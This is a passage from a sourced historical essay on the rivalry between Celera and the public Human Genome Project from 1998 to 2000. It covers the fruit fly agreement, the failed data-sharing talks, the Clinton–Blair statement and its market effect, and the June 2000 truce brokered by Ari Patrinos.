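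Celera planned announcements of this kind. A public relations case study by Holmes (2001) describes the company's decision to publicise its progress rather than the end of the race, and gives the 90 per cent claim as an example. The public project exaggerated too. When it published chromosome 22, which is less than 2 per cent of the genome, Sulston compared the achievement to those of Copernicus and Darwin. He later said he had been thinking of molecular biology as a whole.

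### Did competition end complacency?

Celera's slogan was "Speed matters. Discovery can't wait." Venter argued that the public project had worked slowly while patients died and hurried only once it had a rival. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, agreed that the world was getting the genome well before it otherwise would have, according to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*. Guyer's admission is better evidence, because he was on the public side and Kennedy's journal was about to publish Celera's paper.

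Sulston's memoir also supports Venter, though Venter would have put it differently. Sulston and Waterston proposed a fast draft in 1994 and 1995 but failed to win support for it. In 1995 the Wellcome Trust also did not let the Sanger Centre take on a third of the genome, and Sulston felt that his laboratory was held back for the next two years. Some of the scientists had been ready to go faster for years, and Celera mainly made their funders more willing to pay for it.

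Some of the acceleration would have happened without Celera. Sulston applied to the Trust to match an increase in American funding that he already expected in 1998, and the public laboratories would have bought faster machines once they were on sale. Celera therefore wasn't responsible for all of the two years between the old completion date and the new one. Its effect on the draft is much clearer, and the draft gave researchers most of the genome almost three years before the finished version.

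## The fruit fly agreement that worked and the human genome talks that failed

Celera and the publicly funded scientists also tried to cooperate while they competed. They sequenced the fruit fly genome together, and by March 2000 it was in the public databases for anyone to use. Their talks about the human genome collapsed that month, after a confidential letter reached the newspapers.

### Why Gerald Rubin said yes

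Geneticists have used the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* for about 90 years, and many of its genes have counterparts in humans. Gerald Rubin, of the University of California, Berkeley, led the public effort to sequence the fly's genome. In May 1998 his group was one year into a three-year NIH grant and had finished 20 per cent of the work, according to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), where he later became a vice-president.

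At that month's Cold Spring Harbor meeting, Venter asked Rubin to step outside and offered to sequence the fly for free, as a trial of the whole-genome shotgun method. Rubin told Sulston that Venter had seemed unsure whether he was about to get hit. Rubin accepted immediately, on the condition that Celera put all the data in GenBank.

Rubin had taken on the fly genome largely because nobody else seemed likely to, and he wanted to get back to studying how flies are put together. Thousands of fly researchers were waiting for the sequence, and he saw he could not compete with Celera's machines. He also kept a small sequencing programme going in case the company failed, so he had little to lose.

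Celera needed a success to answer the critics of its method. Mark Adams of Celera described the fly as "a proof-of-principle". The part of the fly's genome that holds most of its genes is about 120 million letters long, one twenty-fifth the length of the human genome. Celera could also check its assembly against the fifth of the sequence that Rubin's group had already finished.

The two sides signed a memorandum in January 1999. NHGRI's *Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project and Celera Shake Hands* (1999) estimated that the agreement could save the public project $10 million and two years. Collins called it "an important pilot" for a similar partnership on the human genome.

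### What the memorandum required

The *Memorandum of Understanding* between Celera Genomics and the Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project divided the work. Rubin's group and its collaborators would read both ends of 12,500 large clones by 1 April 1999, which would help Celera put its fragments in order. They would also map the genome and close the gaps Celera left. Celera would sequence the fly to tenfold coverage by about 1 July, at no cost to the US government.

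Celera then had to start depositing its assembled sequence in GenBank, fast enough for Rubin's group to begin closing gaps. Every stretch longer than 2,000 letters had to be deposited by 1 January 2000. The partners would publish at least two joint papers, with authorship based on each side's contribution, and each would keep the rights to its own inventions.

The memorandum created no legal obligation, and either side could leave with 30 days' notice. But Celera had to publish its data before Rubin's group could help close the gaps, because the group's federal grant barred it from using anyone else's sequence until it was public. Without that help, Celera would have had a rougher genome to show its critics. Its promise to publish was also easy to check, because it specified a database, a minimum length and a date.

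### The notice that lasted less than two days

Celera started sequencing in May 1999 and had enough reads by early September, about two months late. By 8 December, more than 45 million letters were in the public databases, according to the Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project's *News Archive*, and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

Rubin had told Venter that Celera could not copyright the fly data to keep other companies from using them. Then some fly researchers found a notice on the website of the US government centre that runs GenBank, forbidding redistribution of the data. Sulston recounts that Michael Ashburner, a fly geneticist, raised the alarm and Rubin held Celera to the agreement. The notice came down in less than two days. Sulston saw the notice as an attempt by Celera to back out of its promise. It may have been a mistake, but Celera soon wanted a similar restriction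 on the human genome data to stop competitors from repackaging them.

In November 1999 Celera invited about 40 biologists to an "annotation jamboree", where they worked with sequencing and software specialists to find the genes and work out what they might do. The collaboration identified 13,601 genes, about 2,500 of which were already known. In his April 2000 testimony to Congress, Venter called it the finest scientific collaboration he had ever taken part in. But in Ashburner's memoir, *Won for All*, the partnership always seems to be on the verge of breaking down, according to LabLit's review.

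*Science* published the fly genome on 24 March 2000, in papers with 240 authors from eight countries. The sequence still had about 1,600 gaps, which the public laboratories planned to close over the next year. But companies and academics could use it without restrictions, and Celera's subscribers had only a few months' head start. NHGRI's *Science Papers on the Genome Sequence of Fruitfly (Drosophila Melanogaster)* (2000) called Celera's willingness to deposit the data "critical" to the collaboration.

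The release helped Venter's reputation. In TIME's *The Race Is Over* (2000), he complained that nobody had believed he would publish his data, and Ari Patrinos recalled that Rubin had "reassured us all that this was someone to trust". But this came too late for the human genome talks, whose main meeting was on 29 December 1999, three days before Celera's deadline for depositing the fly data.

### Early attempts at a human agreement

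Venter told Congress that before he announced Celera, he had offered Collins and Harold Varmus, then the director of the NIH, the same collaboration he offered Rubin. In practice the offers differed somewhat, because Rubin's group kept an important part of the fly work, while Venter wanted Collins's laboratories to move on to the mouse genome.

Venter also said that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust blocked a deal between Celera and the Department of Energy. An NHGRI archive summary supports his claim about the NIH. The deal, proposed in 1998, covered chromosomes 5, 16 and 19. Collins and Eric Lander objected because they feared that Celera would take ownership of sequences and SNPs meant for the public and put them in secret databases.

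In early 1999, with the fly memorandum just signed, Venter began negotiating a similar agreement with Collins. Sulston thought all the advantages would go to Celera. The draft was vague about free and unrestricted access, which Rubin had made his first condition. It also called for both sides to avoid "inappropriately adversarial comments", just as the public side was planning to be more outspoken in the press. Sulston advised the Wellcome Trust to stay out of it. Another plan, to let people view Celera's data in a special section of GenBank but not download them, also came to nothing.

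The public side could also be grudging about sharing data. Gene Myers, who was developing Celera's assembly software, asked Sulston and Waterston for the raw machine readings from the worm genome to test it. They had published the assembled sequence, but extracting the raw data would take extra work, and they asked for the program in return. Celera offered to pay for the work, and the two sides were still discussing the request when the fly data made it unnecessary.

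### Lander's approach and the "shared principles"

In *Rivals in the Race to Decode Human DNA Agree to Cooperate*, Wade (2000) traces the next round of talks to October 1999, when Lander approached Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who chaired Celera's scientific advisory board. Lander later said he wanted to end the damaging "wars" and get the data into the public domain. Sulston thought Lander also wanted to keep Venter from being the clear winner.

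The fly project had strengthened Celera's position by then. That autumn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rush to Crack Genetic Code Breeds Trouble*, Varmus and other leaders of the public project concluded that they had to consider cooperating with Celera because its techniques were working so well.

The public side was negotiating with Celera before its members had agreed on who should negotiate. Sulston first heard of the talks from a *New York Times* reporter. In mid-November Collins invited him to join a conference call with Celera the next day, then cancelled the call because Venter refused to take part if Sulston was on the line and Waterston insisted that Sulston be there.

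Lander had written a paper for the call, proposing that the two sides start merging their data in the spring or summer of 2000 and publish together by the end of the year, with the complete sequence free for anyone to use. Sulston doubted that Celera would accept this. With the redistribution notice on the fly data in mind, he discussed with his colleagues what safeguards they would need to enforce an agreement. Over the next month Waterston revised Lander's text into a statement of "shared principles". Sulston's papers on it are now in the Wellcome Collection, in a file titled *Celera Fuss* (2000).

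### The meeting of 29 December

The two teams met at Dulles Airport. Collins, Varmus, Waterston and Martin Bobrow, a governor of the Wellcome Trust, represented the public side. Venter came with Tony White, the head of Celera's parent company; Paul Gilman, a Celera executive; and Arnold Levine, a member of Celera's scientific board. Waterston thought his side was bringing "the basis for a compromise", but found that White took a hard line and mainly wanted to know whether the deal would make money.

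| Issue | Public side | Celera |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive commercial rights to the merged data | Six to twelve months | Three to five years |
| The public project's own data releases | Continue | Stop once there was enough combined data to assemble a complete draft |
| Online access for academics | One or more non-commercial websites | Celera's website only |
| Authorship of a paper using both sides' data | Scientists from both sides | No commitment to joint authorship |
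| DNA chips based on the merged data | No special rights for Celera | Celera would license them |

The public side had already made a concession. Lander's paper had ruled out any restrictions on use, but Collins was now prepared to let Celera keep commercial rivals away from the merged data for up to a year.

Accounts differ on how long Celera wanted the restrictions to last. Sulston's memoir gives three to five years, and the Sanger Institute's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000) gives up to four. The *Los Angeles Times* reported five, based on the public side's letter, and California Healthline's *Human Gene Map* gave an end date of 2005. These figures may all refer to the same proposal, since a restriction ending in 2005 would last about five years from the talks but about four from the publication of a merged genome at the end of 2000.

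Sulston was not at the meeting and disliked the whole idea of a deal, so his account needs support from Celera's side. In the *Los Angeles Times*, White generally confirmed the letter's description of Celera's demands and objected mainly to the word "monopoly". He considered six to twelve months of exclusivity "pretty meaningless" and would not "give something to our competitors". Venter told Congress that Celera wanted only the kind of legal protection that European databases had, so that other database companies could not sell its product. That more modest aim is hard to reconcile with the demands White confirmed, which extended to DNA chips and to improvements that the public laboratories would make after the merger.

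The word "monopoly" was partly fair. Anyone could have kept using the public data already released. But if the public project had stopped releasing data and Celera had held exclusive rights to the project's later improvements, only Celera could have sold an up-to-date genome.

Celera's demands make more sense given that, without a deal, it could still build its product partly from the public data. To make sharing its own data worthwhile, it needed something it could not already get for free, such as control over what competitors did with the merged genome. The public side had little to trade because it had already committed to releasing its data openly. White told the *Los Angeles Times* that the collapse of the talks "is not bad for us".

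Celera was much less willing to let the public laboratories use its data. It considered releasing the data on DVD but did not want the laboratories to use it to finish their own sequence. Its negotiators also suggested that, without an agreement, Celera might write its own paper using the combined data. The public negotiators called this "a breach of scientific ethics". Celera was entitled to use the public sequence, but the scientists who had produced it expected a share of the credit if it appeared in a rival's paper.

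### A confidential letter in the newspapers

After the meeting Collins tried repeatedly to reach Venter, hoping the two sides could at least publish simultaneously if they could not merge their data. According to the public side, Venter did not reply for two months. Collins did speak to White, who would not change his position. A summary of Collins's files, NHGRI's *Celera, 10/99--2/00, 2000* (2000), adds that White was unhappy about an article that raised fears of a Celera monopoly. He told the public side, on Venter's behalf, that Celera did not want to negotiate on their terms.

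Collins drafted a letter that listed the disagreements and his attempts to restart the talks. The four public negotiators signed it, marked it "Confidential" and sent it to Venter on 28 February 2000. If he did not answer by Monday 6 March, they would assume he had lost interest in collaborating. Sulston writes that everyone involved understood that the contents would probably become public, so the letter also put the public side's case on record.

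In the same week, PE Corporation sold 3.8 million Celera shares at $225 each, for a total of $855 million. The public side waited for the sale to close, because releasing the letter sooner might have looked like illegal sabotage. The Wellcome Trust then gave the letter to the press over the weekend, a day before Venter's deadline. The NIH could not leak it, because a government agency doing so against an American company would have been disastrous in Washington. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust said that Celera's silence had forced the Wellcome Trust to act.

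Sulston had expected the letter to turn opinion against Celera, but admits that releasing it early had the opposite effect. Martinson (2000) reported in the *Guardian* that White called the release "slimy" and Venter called it "a low-life thing to do". Venter also taunted the public side for not leaking the letter sooner, in time to damage the share sale. The dispute over who should control the human genome was now partly about manners, and Celera could complain of a broken confidence even though it had ignored its partners for two months.

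Celera also accused the public project of sabotaging the talks so that it could make a deal with another company. Collins had been negotiating with Incyte about paying it to do some sequencing. He called the accusation "fanciful", and Sulston says those negotiations had nothing to do with the breakdown, but discovering them must have made it harder for Celera to trust Collins.

On 7 March the public project announced that the talks had failed. Bobrow said the project had hoped to allow Celera a "reasonable commercial return". Venter replied the same day that he was still interested in "good faith discussions", though Celera still needed an assurance that other companies could not repackage and resell its data. White told the *Los Angeles Times*, "I don't want to talk to these people anymore."

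### Why the fly agreement held

The two negotiations ended differently mostly because of money. Celera gained a tested method and some goodwill from the fruit fly project, and it could afford to give the sequence away because few companies would have paid much for it. The human genome was the product that had led investors to buy Celera's shares. Venter signed the fly agreement for Celera, but White joined the human genome talks himself and represented the shareholders.

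Rubin also had more to offer Celera than the public human project did. Celera needed his group to read the ends of clones, build a map and close gaps, and the group changed its plans to do this work. The public human project, by contrast, would keep producing and releasing its sequence whatever Celera did.

The memorandum's precise promise mattered more once the work was under way, because Rubin could point to specific wording when the redistribution notice appeared. The notice was also on a public website, where thousands of fly researchers might see it. Celera's terms for the human genome would have made a breach harder to detect. If academics could reach the merged data only through Celera's website, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether the free version was complete or lagged behind the paid version. And if the public laboratories had stopped releasing data, nobody would have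 had a current public version to compare it with.

These safeguards explain why the fly agreement survived, but they could not have settled the disagreement in the human talks over whether exclusivity should last one year or five. Those talks failed over the terms, before either side had committed to anything.

### No referee

Roberts gave Wade a different explanation, that the December meeting lacked a "referee" who could have taken both sides "by the scruff of the neck". The fly project had no referee either, but it had fewer people to manage. The memorandum named Rubin and Venter as the contacts for any problem, and when one arose, Rubin dealt with it himself. The human talks involved the NIH, a British charity, several rival laboratories, and a company whose president and parent company seemed to want different things.

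A referee could not have made White accept one year, but might have discovered before 29 December that he would demand several. Waterston said that Celera's position was quite different from what he had been led to expect, so the informal contacts of the autumn had apparently given the public side too much hope. Someone both sides trusted could also have carried messages in January and February, when Collins was trying unsuccessfully to reach Venter.

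Norton Zinder, a microbiologist on Celera's scientific board, tried to fill this role after the exchange of letters. He asked Ruth Kirschstein, who had replaced Varmus as acting head of the NIH, for a meeting without Collins, whom he partly blamed for the failure in December. Venter was also refusing to meet Collins again. At the last minute, both Collins and Venter came to the meeting in March. Zinder told Wade that Kirschstein had insisted on bringing Collins but promised he wouldn't say a word. Collins "swore he would be like a monk", according to Zinder, but then spoke up. This meeting also broke down.

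Zinder also claimed that Venter had offered the same deal in March that the two sides were about to accept in June. If so, bad relations prevented a settlement that was already available. Kirschstein's spokeswoman disputed this, and said that Kirschstein did not remember promising that Collins would stay silent. Zinder advised Celera and Kirschstein was Collins's superior, so neither was neutral.

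## The Clinton–Blair statement and White House pressure

On 14 March 2000, a week after the public project announced that its talks with Celera had failed, Clinton and Blair issued a joint statement on access to genome data. It was three paragraphs long and changed no law, but Celera lost about a fifth of its market value that day.

### What the two leaders asked for

In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2000), the two leaders said that "raw fundamental data on the human genome", including the DNA sequence and its variations, should be freely available to scientists everywhere. They applauded the public project for releasing such data rapidly and recommended the policy to other scientists. They also expected "intellectual property protection for gene-based inventions" to play an important role in developing new health care products. They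 did not name any company, set a deadline or use the word "patent".

Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser, spent most of a press briefing explaining the statement's limits. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Dr. Neal Lane* (2000), he told reporters that it did not require anyone to release anything and did not change patent law. Collins, who was briefing with him, called it an "exhortation". When a reporter asked whether the government was just encouraging companies to do what it already did, Lane said that was the essence of it.

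Clinton went further that afternoon. In *Remarks on Presenting the National Medals of Science and Technology* (2000), he announced a "groundbreaking agreement" with Britain and urged corporations to adopt the public project's 24-hour release rule. He wanted the profits of genome research measured "not in dollars but in the betterment of human life". A few sentences later he said that companies needed patent protection and that the government had an interest in their getting it.

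### More than a year of lobbying

Sulston credits Mike Dexter, director of the Wellcome Trust, with starting the lobbying for the statement more than a year earlier. Government e-mails that the *Guardian* obtained under US freedom of information law support this date. The newspaper reported on them in September 1999, in an article reprinted in *Clinton/Blair to stop gene patents; Rifkin goes after seed corps* (Aharonian, 1999). In December 1998 Lane told a colleague that Blair might approach Clinton about a written agreement on the genome project, and that Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, was handling the matter for Blair. Varmus, who still ran the NIH, saw no real need for an agreement but did not object to one. Lane and Sainsbury discussed it at meetings of science ministers in Kyoto and Williamsburg.

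The *Guardian* reported that the agreement would require laboratories to give up their patent rights, which made it much stronger than the one that emerged. According to Bunk's *Researchers Feel Threatened by Disease Gene Patents*, Lane's office denied that the report was accurate. The newspaper may have overstated the plan, since the e-mails it quoted mention cooperation but not patents. The negotiators may also have retreated from a stronger plan. In October 1999 Celera announced its 6,500 provisional patent applications. A report carried by IATP, an American farm and trade policy institute, called this a blow to the talks between the two governments.

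Reporters at Lane's briefing suspected that the White House had timed the statement to put pressure on Celera. Lane and Collins denied it, and Sulston calls the timing a coincidence. This is believable because the e-mails show that the two governments were discussing an agreement a year before Celera's talks with the public project broke down. But the governments certainly had Celera in mind. According to the *Guardian*, Blair had used Sainsbury to press Washington to scrap the Department of Energy's separate deal with the company. One e-mail confirms that the department withdrew from the deal and agreed to work with the NIH and the Wellcome Trust on any future one.

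Lane said Venter agreed with the principle of the statement, though Lane did not think anyone had shown Celera the text in advance. Celera welcomed it the same day and called its own mission "completely consistent" with global access to the data. Celera could easily say this because Clinton and Blair had not specified how soon a company should release its data or whether it could restrict resale of the data, the points on which the talks had failed.

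### The mistaken report and the market

That morning, CBS's White House correspondent reported that Clinton and Blair had reached an agreement "aimed at banning the patenting of single genes". This was wrong, and the White House was partly responsible. CBS News' *U.S., Britain Discourage Gene Patents* quotes Clinton's press secretary, Joe Lockhart, as saying the Patent Office had decided that scientists could not obtain patents for individual genes. The office had in fact been granting them for years. BioCentury's *$10.4B knocked off genomics stocks* (2000) attributes the sell-off to erroneous reports of this kind and cites MSNBC's paraphrase of Lockhart's remark.

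Lockhart was more careful at his midday briefing, but investors were already selling by then. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Joe Lockhart* (2000), he said that companies would keep their rights to products they developed from the sequence, and that the statement "does not force private companies to participate".

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 200 points, or 4.1 per cent. This was its second-largest fall in points ever, although eight of the ten largest had come in the first eleven weeks of 2000, when the index was unusually high and volatile. The Nasdaq biotechnology index fell 12 to 13 per cent. Celera fell $39.25 to $149.25, according to CNNfn (2000), which is a drop of 21 per cent. Other reports range from 19 to 25 per cent. The 25 per cent figure comes from CNNfn's *Biotech takes a beating* (2000), which gives a final price of $142 but implies the same starting price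 of about $189.

Sulston writes that ten biotech companies lost a total of $30 billion in a day, while BioCentury puts the total loss at $10.4 billion. Both figures could be right, because BioCentury counted only genomics companies and Sulston's ten may have included large biotech firms such as Amgen, which fell 10 per cent, and Immunex, which fell 17 per cent. The $30 billion is therefore not a reliable measure of the losses at companies that sold genome data.

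Some of the loss would have happened anyway. The Nasdaq had already fallen 141 points on Monday, before the statement, and on Tuesday Microsoft, Cisco and Intel fell by 3 to 4 per cent. If Celera would otherwise have fallen by as much as they did, the statement and the false reports about it caused about 17 of the 21 percentage points of its fall. The true figure may be a little higher, because the biotech losses helped pull the other shares down. One strategist told CNNfn that the market "was doing OK until the biotechs got slammed".

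Over a longer period the statement matters less:

| Date in 2000 | Celera share price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1 March | $225 | Celera's parent company sells new shares. |
| 13 March | $188.50 | The talks with the public project have failed. |
| 14 March | $149.25 | Clinton and Blair issue their statement. |
| 4 April | about $74 | Technology shares have fallen widely. |
| 5 April | $115 | Clinton publicly supports gene patents. |

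Celera's share price fell by about $151 between the share sale and 4 April, and only a quarter of that fall came on the day of the statement. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), which is hostile to the industry but useful for dates, traces the start of the decline to 6 March, when news of the failed talks reached investors. The largest part of the fall came after 14 March, when the White House had already corrected the reports about patents. The Nasdaq had peaked on 10 March, and the long collapse in technology shares was beginning.

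Biotech shares were also expensive. The Nasdaq biotechnology index had doubled in 1999 and, even after the fall, was still up 37 per cent for the year. Osborne, a trade journalist, wrote that speculators who had moved into genomics from internet shares sold as if they had been waiting for an excuse.

On 5 April Clinton tried to repair the damage. "Tony Blair and I crashed the market there for a day," he said in *Remarks at the First Session of the White House Conference* (Clinton, 2000), adding that he had not meant to. He repeated that basic sequence should be public and that anyone who found a specific commercial application should be able to patent it. Celera's shares rose 56 per cent that day, according to BioCentury's *Clinton* (2000), and two other genomics companies gained more than a third. Some of this may have been a rebound from very low prices, because Clinton's position on patents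 had not changed since March.

### A higher bar for gene patents

The Patent Office was changing its rules, but not in the way Lockhart had described. In December 1999 it proposed stricter guidelines on what counted as a useful invention, and it made them final in January 2001. An applicant for a gene patent now had to describe a specific, substantial and credible use.

A use was specific if it was particular to the gene being patented. Any piece of DNA can serve as a probe for finding matching DNA, so saying only that a gene could be used as a probe was not enough. A use was substantial if it had some real-world value beyond further research into what the gene did, and credible if an expert in the field would believe it. The guidelines therefore made it much harder to patent a sequence whose function nobody knew, but companies could still patent genes.

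Both sides could accept this. Venter told British television in June that the higher bar was "good news for everybody". TIME reported that he and Collins had agreed that patents were appropriate only once someone understood a gene's function. The industry had little reason to defend patents on raw sequence, since its trade association, BIO (2000), had said on the day of the joint statement that nobody would ever get one. Stricter rules could even help a company like Celera, which planned to study a few hundred genes closely, compete with companies seeking patents on thousands of genes they knew little about.

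The guidelines probably did more than the joint statement to settle the patent dispute, since they set out which applications examiners should reject. Because of the guidelines, Collins and Venter also didn't have to negotiate their own patent policy.

### "Fix it"

That spring, Clinton sent Lane a note: "Fix it…make these guys work together." TIME does not date the note, but Sulston places it shortly before Collins and Venter began to meet in May. Lane later confirmed that Clinton had pressed for a settlement, according to the *Nature* editorial *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* (2020).

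Sulston gives a political explanation. He says many Republicans supported Celera, hoping to win over a biotech industry that had just lost a great deal of money, while many Democrats supported the public project. Vice-President Al Gore was running for president in November, and a continuing fight could hurt him. This is plausible, but Sulston was watching from England and names no members of Congress. A White House fact sheet from March shows that federal spending on the genome project rose every year from 1993 to 2000, mostly under a Republican Congress, so the split did not extend to the budget.

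Collins was the easier of the two men to pressure, because he worked for the government. On 6 April Celera announced that it had finished sequencing one person's genome, with elevenfold coverage. Sulston and his colleagues worked out that the elevenfold figure counted the full length of each fragment, although Celera had read only the ends. A day or two later, at a scientific meeting in Vancouver, someone asked Collins why the public project was continuing if Celera had finished. Collins explained what the figure meant and told the audience not to believe anyone who claimed within the next two years to have finished the genome.

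Celera's shares, which had risen on the announcement, fell sharply. Collins's department then put out a statement that he "didn't say anything critical of Celera in his speech". After that he avoided discussing Celera in public, and cancelled a seminar at Columbia University in June. Gene Myers of Celera did speak there, and according to Sulston, most of the audience left convinced that the company had succeeded.

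Sulston was appalled and considered this deliberate muzzling. Collins said, more mildly, that Washington wanted biotech companies to flourish, so he had to watch his language "in order not to set off alarm bells". Sulston could speak freely because the Wellcome Trust funded his laboratory and agreed with him. But a government official whose remarks can move a company's share price has good reason to be careful, even when the remarks are accurate. Collins's silence also removed one source of public insults, which made a truce easier to reach, but it left Celera's claims largely unchallenged in the United States.

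### How the government moved both sides without a law

The government had leverage over Collins because it employed him and funded his programme. In 2000 the federal genome programme received $424.8 million, 40 per cent more than in 1998, and the White House was asking Congress for $448 million for the following year. No one appears to have threatened to cut this funding, but Collins needed the support of both the president and Congress, and the heads of other NIH institutes were also urging him to settle.

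None of this money gave the White House any power over Celera, which had just raised $855 million from investors. That cash let Celera keep sequencing after its share price fell, but the fall mattered to people who owned shares or options. In June TIME valued Venter's options at nearly $351 million with the shares at $125.25, which implies at least 2.8 million options. If he already held them in March, he lost at least $110 million on paper on the day of the statement. TIME lists this "beating in the marketplace" and his loss of respect among other scientists among the reasons he was ready to talk.

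But investors' fear was a poor tool for a government to use deliberately. Clinton had not intended to frighten investors, could not control how far the fear spread, and had to reassure the industry three weeks later. This gave him a reason to prefer a private settlement to more public statements about who should own the genome.

Prestige was more useful, because both men wanted it and a president could offer it to both. Recognition at the White House would give Venter the standing that many scientists denied him and protect Collins from the charge that a company had beaten his project. On 14 March, an analyst at the investment bank Chase H&Q had guessed that Clinton and Blair were positioning themselves for some kind of agreement between the public and private sides.

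Clinton wanted the two teams to stop fighting, but nobody in the White House asked either one to sequence more slowly, and both kept working. Clinton's note to Lane gave no terms for a settlement, so Collins and Venter had to work them out themselves.

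## The private meetings and the joint announcement of June 2000

Collins and Venter worked out their settlement over beer and pizza in four meetings at the home of Ari Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's part of the public project. The first meeting was on 7 May 2000, and on 26 June they appeared together at the White House for the joint announcement.

### Who made the first move

In the *White House Press Briefing* (2000) after the ceremony on 26 June, reporters asked how the joint announcement had come about. Collins said he had telephoned Patrinos in late April and asked, "can we try this", and that Patrinos had quickly agreed. Venter said Patrinos had arranged "a secret meeting", which became the first of a long series.

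In an oral history that NHGRI (2019) recorded in 2013, Patrinos says that before the April call he had kept asking Collins to let him try. Collins answered that he first needed the support of the directors of his sequencing centres, and Patrinos told him that in that case it would never happen. TIME, which interviewed all three men together on the Thursday before the announcement, also reports that Patrinos had been lobbying Collins. In the April call, then, Collins was probably accepting an offer he had been putting off.

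Sulston begins the story with Clinton's "Fix it" note to Lane. Patrinos insists that nobody in his department told him to do anything. He told his immediate superior about his plan, and informed the under-secretary of energy, Ernest Moniz, only near the end. Both accounts can be right, because Clinton mainly pressured Collins. That pressure may explain why Collins called when he did, but the White House does not seem to have chosen Patrinos as the host.

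It is also unclear who first suggested a tie. Patrinos thinks it "may have been" his idea. Four days before the ceremony, Wade reported that the public side was accepting Celera's proposal to declare a joint victory on Celera's timetable. Patrinos was speaking 13 years later, and Wade's informants were mostly on Celera's side, so I would not give either version much weight.

### Why both men trusted Patrinos

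Patrinos was not neutral, since his department paid for one of the public project's five largest centres. He says he acted largely out of fondness for Collins, who he thought would suffer most if the project ended in embarrassment. Patrinos could have gone back to climate research, which he also managed, and he expected Venter to start something else.

But Venter had good reasons to trust Patrinos. In the mid-1990s Patrinos had overruled his own reviewers to support Venter's shotgun sequencing of microbes. He knew about the plan for Celera well before its announcement in 1998 and kept it secret. He welcomed the plan because he thought the scientists in his department's laboratories, who preferred research to routine sequencing, needed "a swift kick in the pants".

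He also had little sympathy for the strictest defenders of daily data release. He had accepted the Bermuda Principles, but he told Maxson and Cook-Deegan (2011) that he thought of them as "the religious issue" and never believed that same-day release made much difference. His department had always looked for private partners.

Collins knew Patrinos as a neighbour and a loyal ally. Patrinos had merged the genome work of three quarrelling national laboratories into one institute and subjected it to the same scrutiny as the rest of the public project. He and Collins had met regularly for breakfast since 1995, and by the spring of 2000 they were doing so almost every week or two. On Sundays Patrinos walked in the park with Venter and his dogs. Collins and Venter both told him things in confidence, and he says he never passed them on.

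Patrinos had close ties to both sides, unlike Zinder and Kirschstein, who had arranged the failed meeting in March. His department's modest share of the sequencing probably also helped, since he was not competing with Collins or Venter for the credit.

Patrinos had already tried once to make peace. In 1998 his department proposed an agreement with Celera, which he says could have been almost "meaningless" as long as it made relations look better. Collins was unhappy about it but worked on the draft. Then Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust found out, the British objections reached Harold Varmus at the NIH, and Varmus berated Patrinos's staff at a meeting with other leaders of the public project. Patrinos came to believe that "palace guards" around both Collins and Venter would block any compromise they heard about, so this time he kept the talks informal and told almost nobody.

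### Four meetings in Rockville

On 7 May the three men met in the living room of Patrinos's town house in Rockville, Maryland. Patrinos told TIME that he had never seen the other two so tense. They relaxed when they discovered that they both felt the press had treated them unfairly. They then began to talk about science over pizza and beer, and Patrinos only occasionally had to help the conversation along.

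Blaming the press was convenient because it spared both men from having to apologise. Collins also blamed it at the White House, where he told reporters that their stories had exaggerated the hostility and made the project look like "a cat fight". But the reporters had not invented the *Mad* magazine comparison or the phrase "a low-life thing to do". Venter was franker in the TIME interview, admitting that everyone in the room had said things they now regretted, and Collins agreed.

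At the second meeting, in the basement, they discussed possible terms for a settlement. They considered merging the two programmes, and Patrinos recalls that some of the ideas were unrealistic. But he left confident that they would reach an agreement. The three also spoke by telephone, and Patrinos kept detailed notes of the calls. The last meeting was in the week before the ceremony, with a few aides present.

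That year, probably during the talks, Collins and Venter shook hands and complimented each other at an NIH conference on cancer genetics. Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome rivals make up* describes their impromptu press briefing there, at which Venter told reporters, "There's no reason for there to be wars."

### What the other go-betweens contributed

Zinder and Richard Roberts, both members of Celera's scientific board, had spent months trying to persuade the two sides to combine their work. When that failed, they argued that the competitors should at least coordinate their publications, and this became a central part of the truce. They also did not want the NIH, which pays for most biomedical research in the United States, to look defeated. "Celera doesn't want the N.I.H. to lose," Zinder told Wade.

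Eric Lander's contribution in the spring is harder to establish. He had opened the contacts with Celera in the autumn of 1999 and exchanged emails with Venter about making the project more peaceful. The *Nature* editorial *When the White House knew how to do diplomacy* names him and Patrinos as the principal brokers, but does not explain what he did after the talks collapsed. Lander plays no part in Patrinos's account of the four meetings.

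Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, visited the United States and discussed with the White House's science advisers a plan for both countries and both projects to make the announcement simultaneously. The British scientists and the Wellcome Trust had no part in the Rockville meetings, but this plan at least gave them a part in the announcement.

Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, was discussing publication with both sides. "The facts haven't changed much but the relationships have become more cordial," he told Wade.

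### The terms and the omissions

Clinton announced the plans for publication and a conference in his speech, which also appears in *White House Press Briefing* (2000). TIME and Wade reported the promises about public behaviour.

| Subject | What the two sides agreed |
|---|---|
| Announcement | They would announce their results together at the White House. |
| Publication | They would publish separate papers at the same time, later in 2000. |
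| Conference | After publication, the two teams would meet to compare their results and methods. |
| Public criticism | They would try to stop criticising each other in public. |

Part of this was only an understanding. Zinder told Wade, "It's understood that Craig won't say 'I won'." The conference was also less than some people had hoped for. The two sides had discussed a joint jamboree like the one Celera held for the fruit fly, but when a reporter asked on 26 June whether this was the plan, Venter said no. The papers did not appear until February 2001, after what Russo's *Negotiating the Human Genome* calls "drawn-out negotiations".

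Under the truce, the two sides neither pooled their data nor agreed on a common rule for access. Wade reported that it was already too late to combine their sequencing. Collins told the briefing that the public project would go on releasing its sequence every 24 hours. Venter said that Celera's data were available to subscribers and that academic scientists could use them through the company's website once it had published. Celera had demanded the same kind of academic access in December, so it had conceded little. Clinton's promise that publication would benefit researchers "in every corner of the globe" made the two policies sound more alike than they were.

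The disputes that ended the December talks had all come from the plan to merge the data. Once Collins and Venter gave up on merging, each could keep his own policy, and Tony White no longer had to worry about giving something to Celera's competitors. Venter could probably have secured simultaneous publication months earlier if he had returned Collins's calls.

### What secrecy cost the public project

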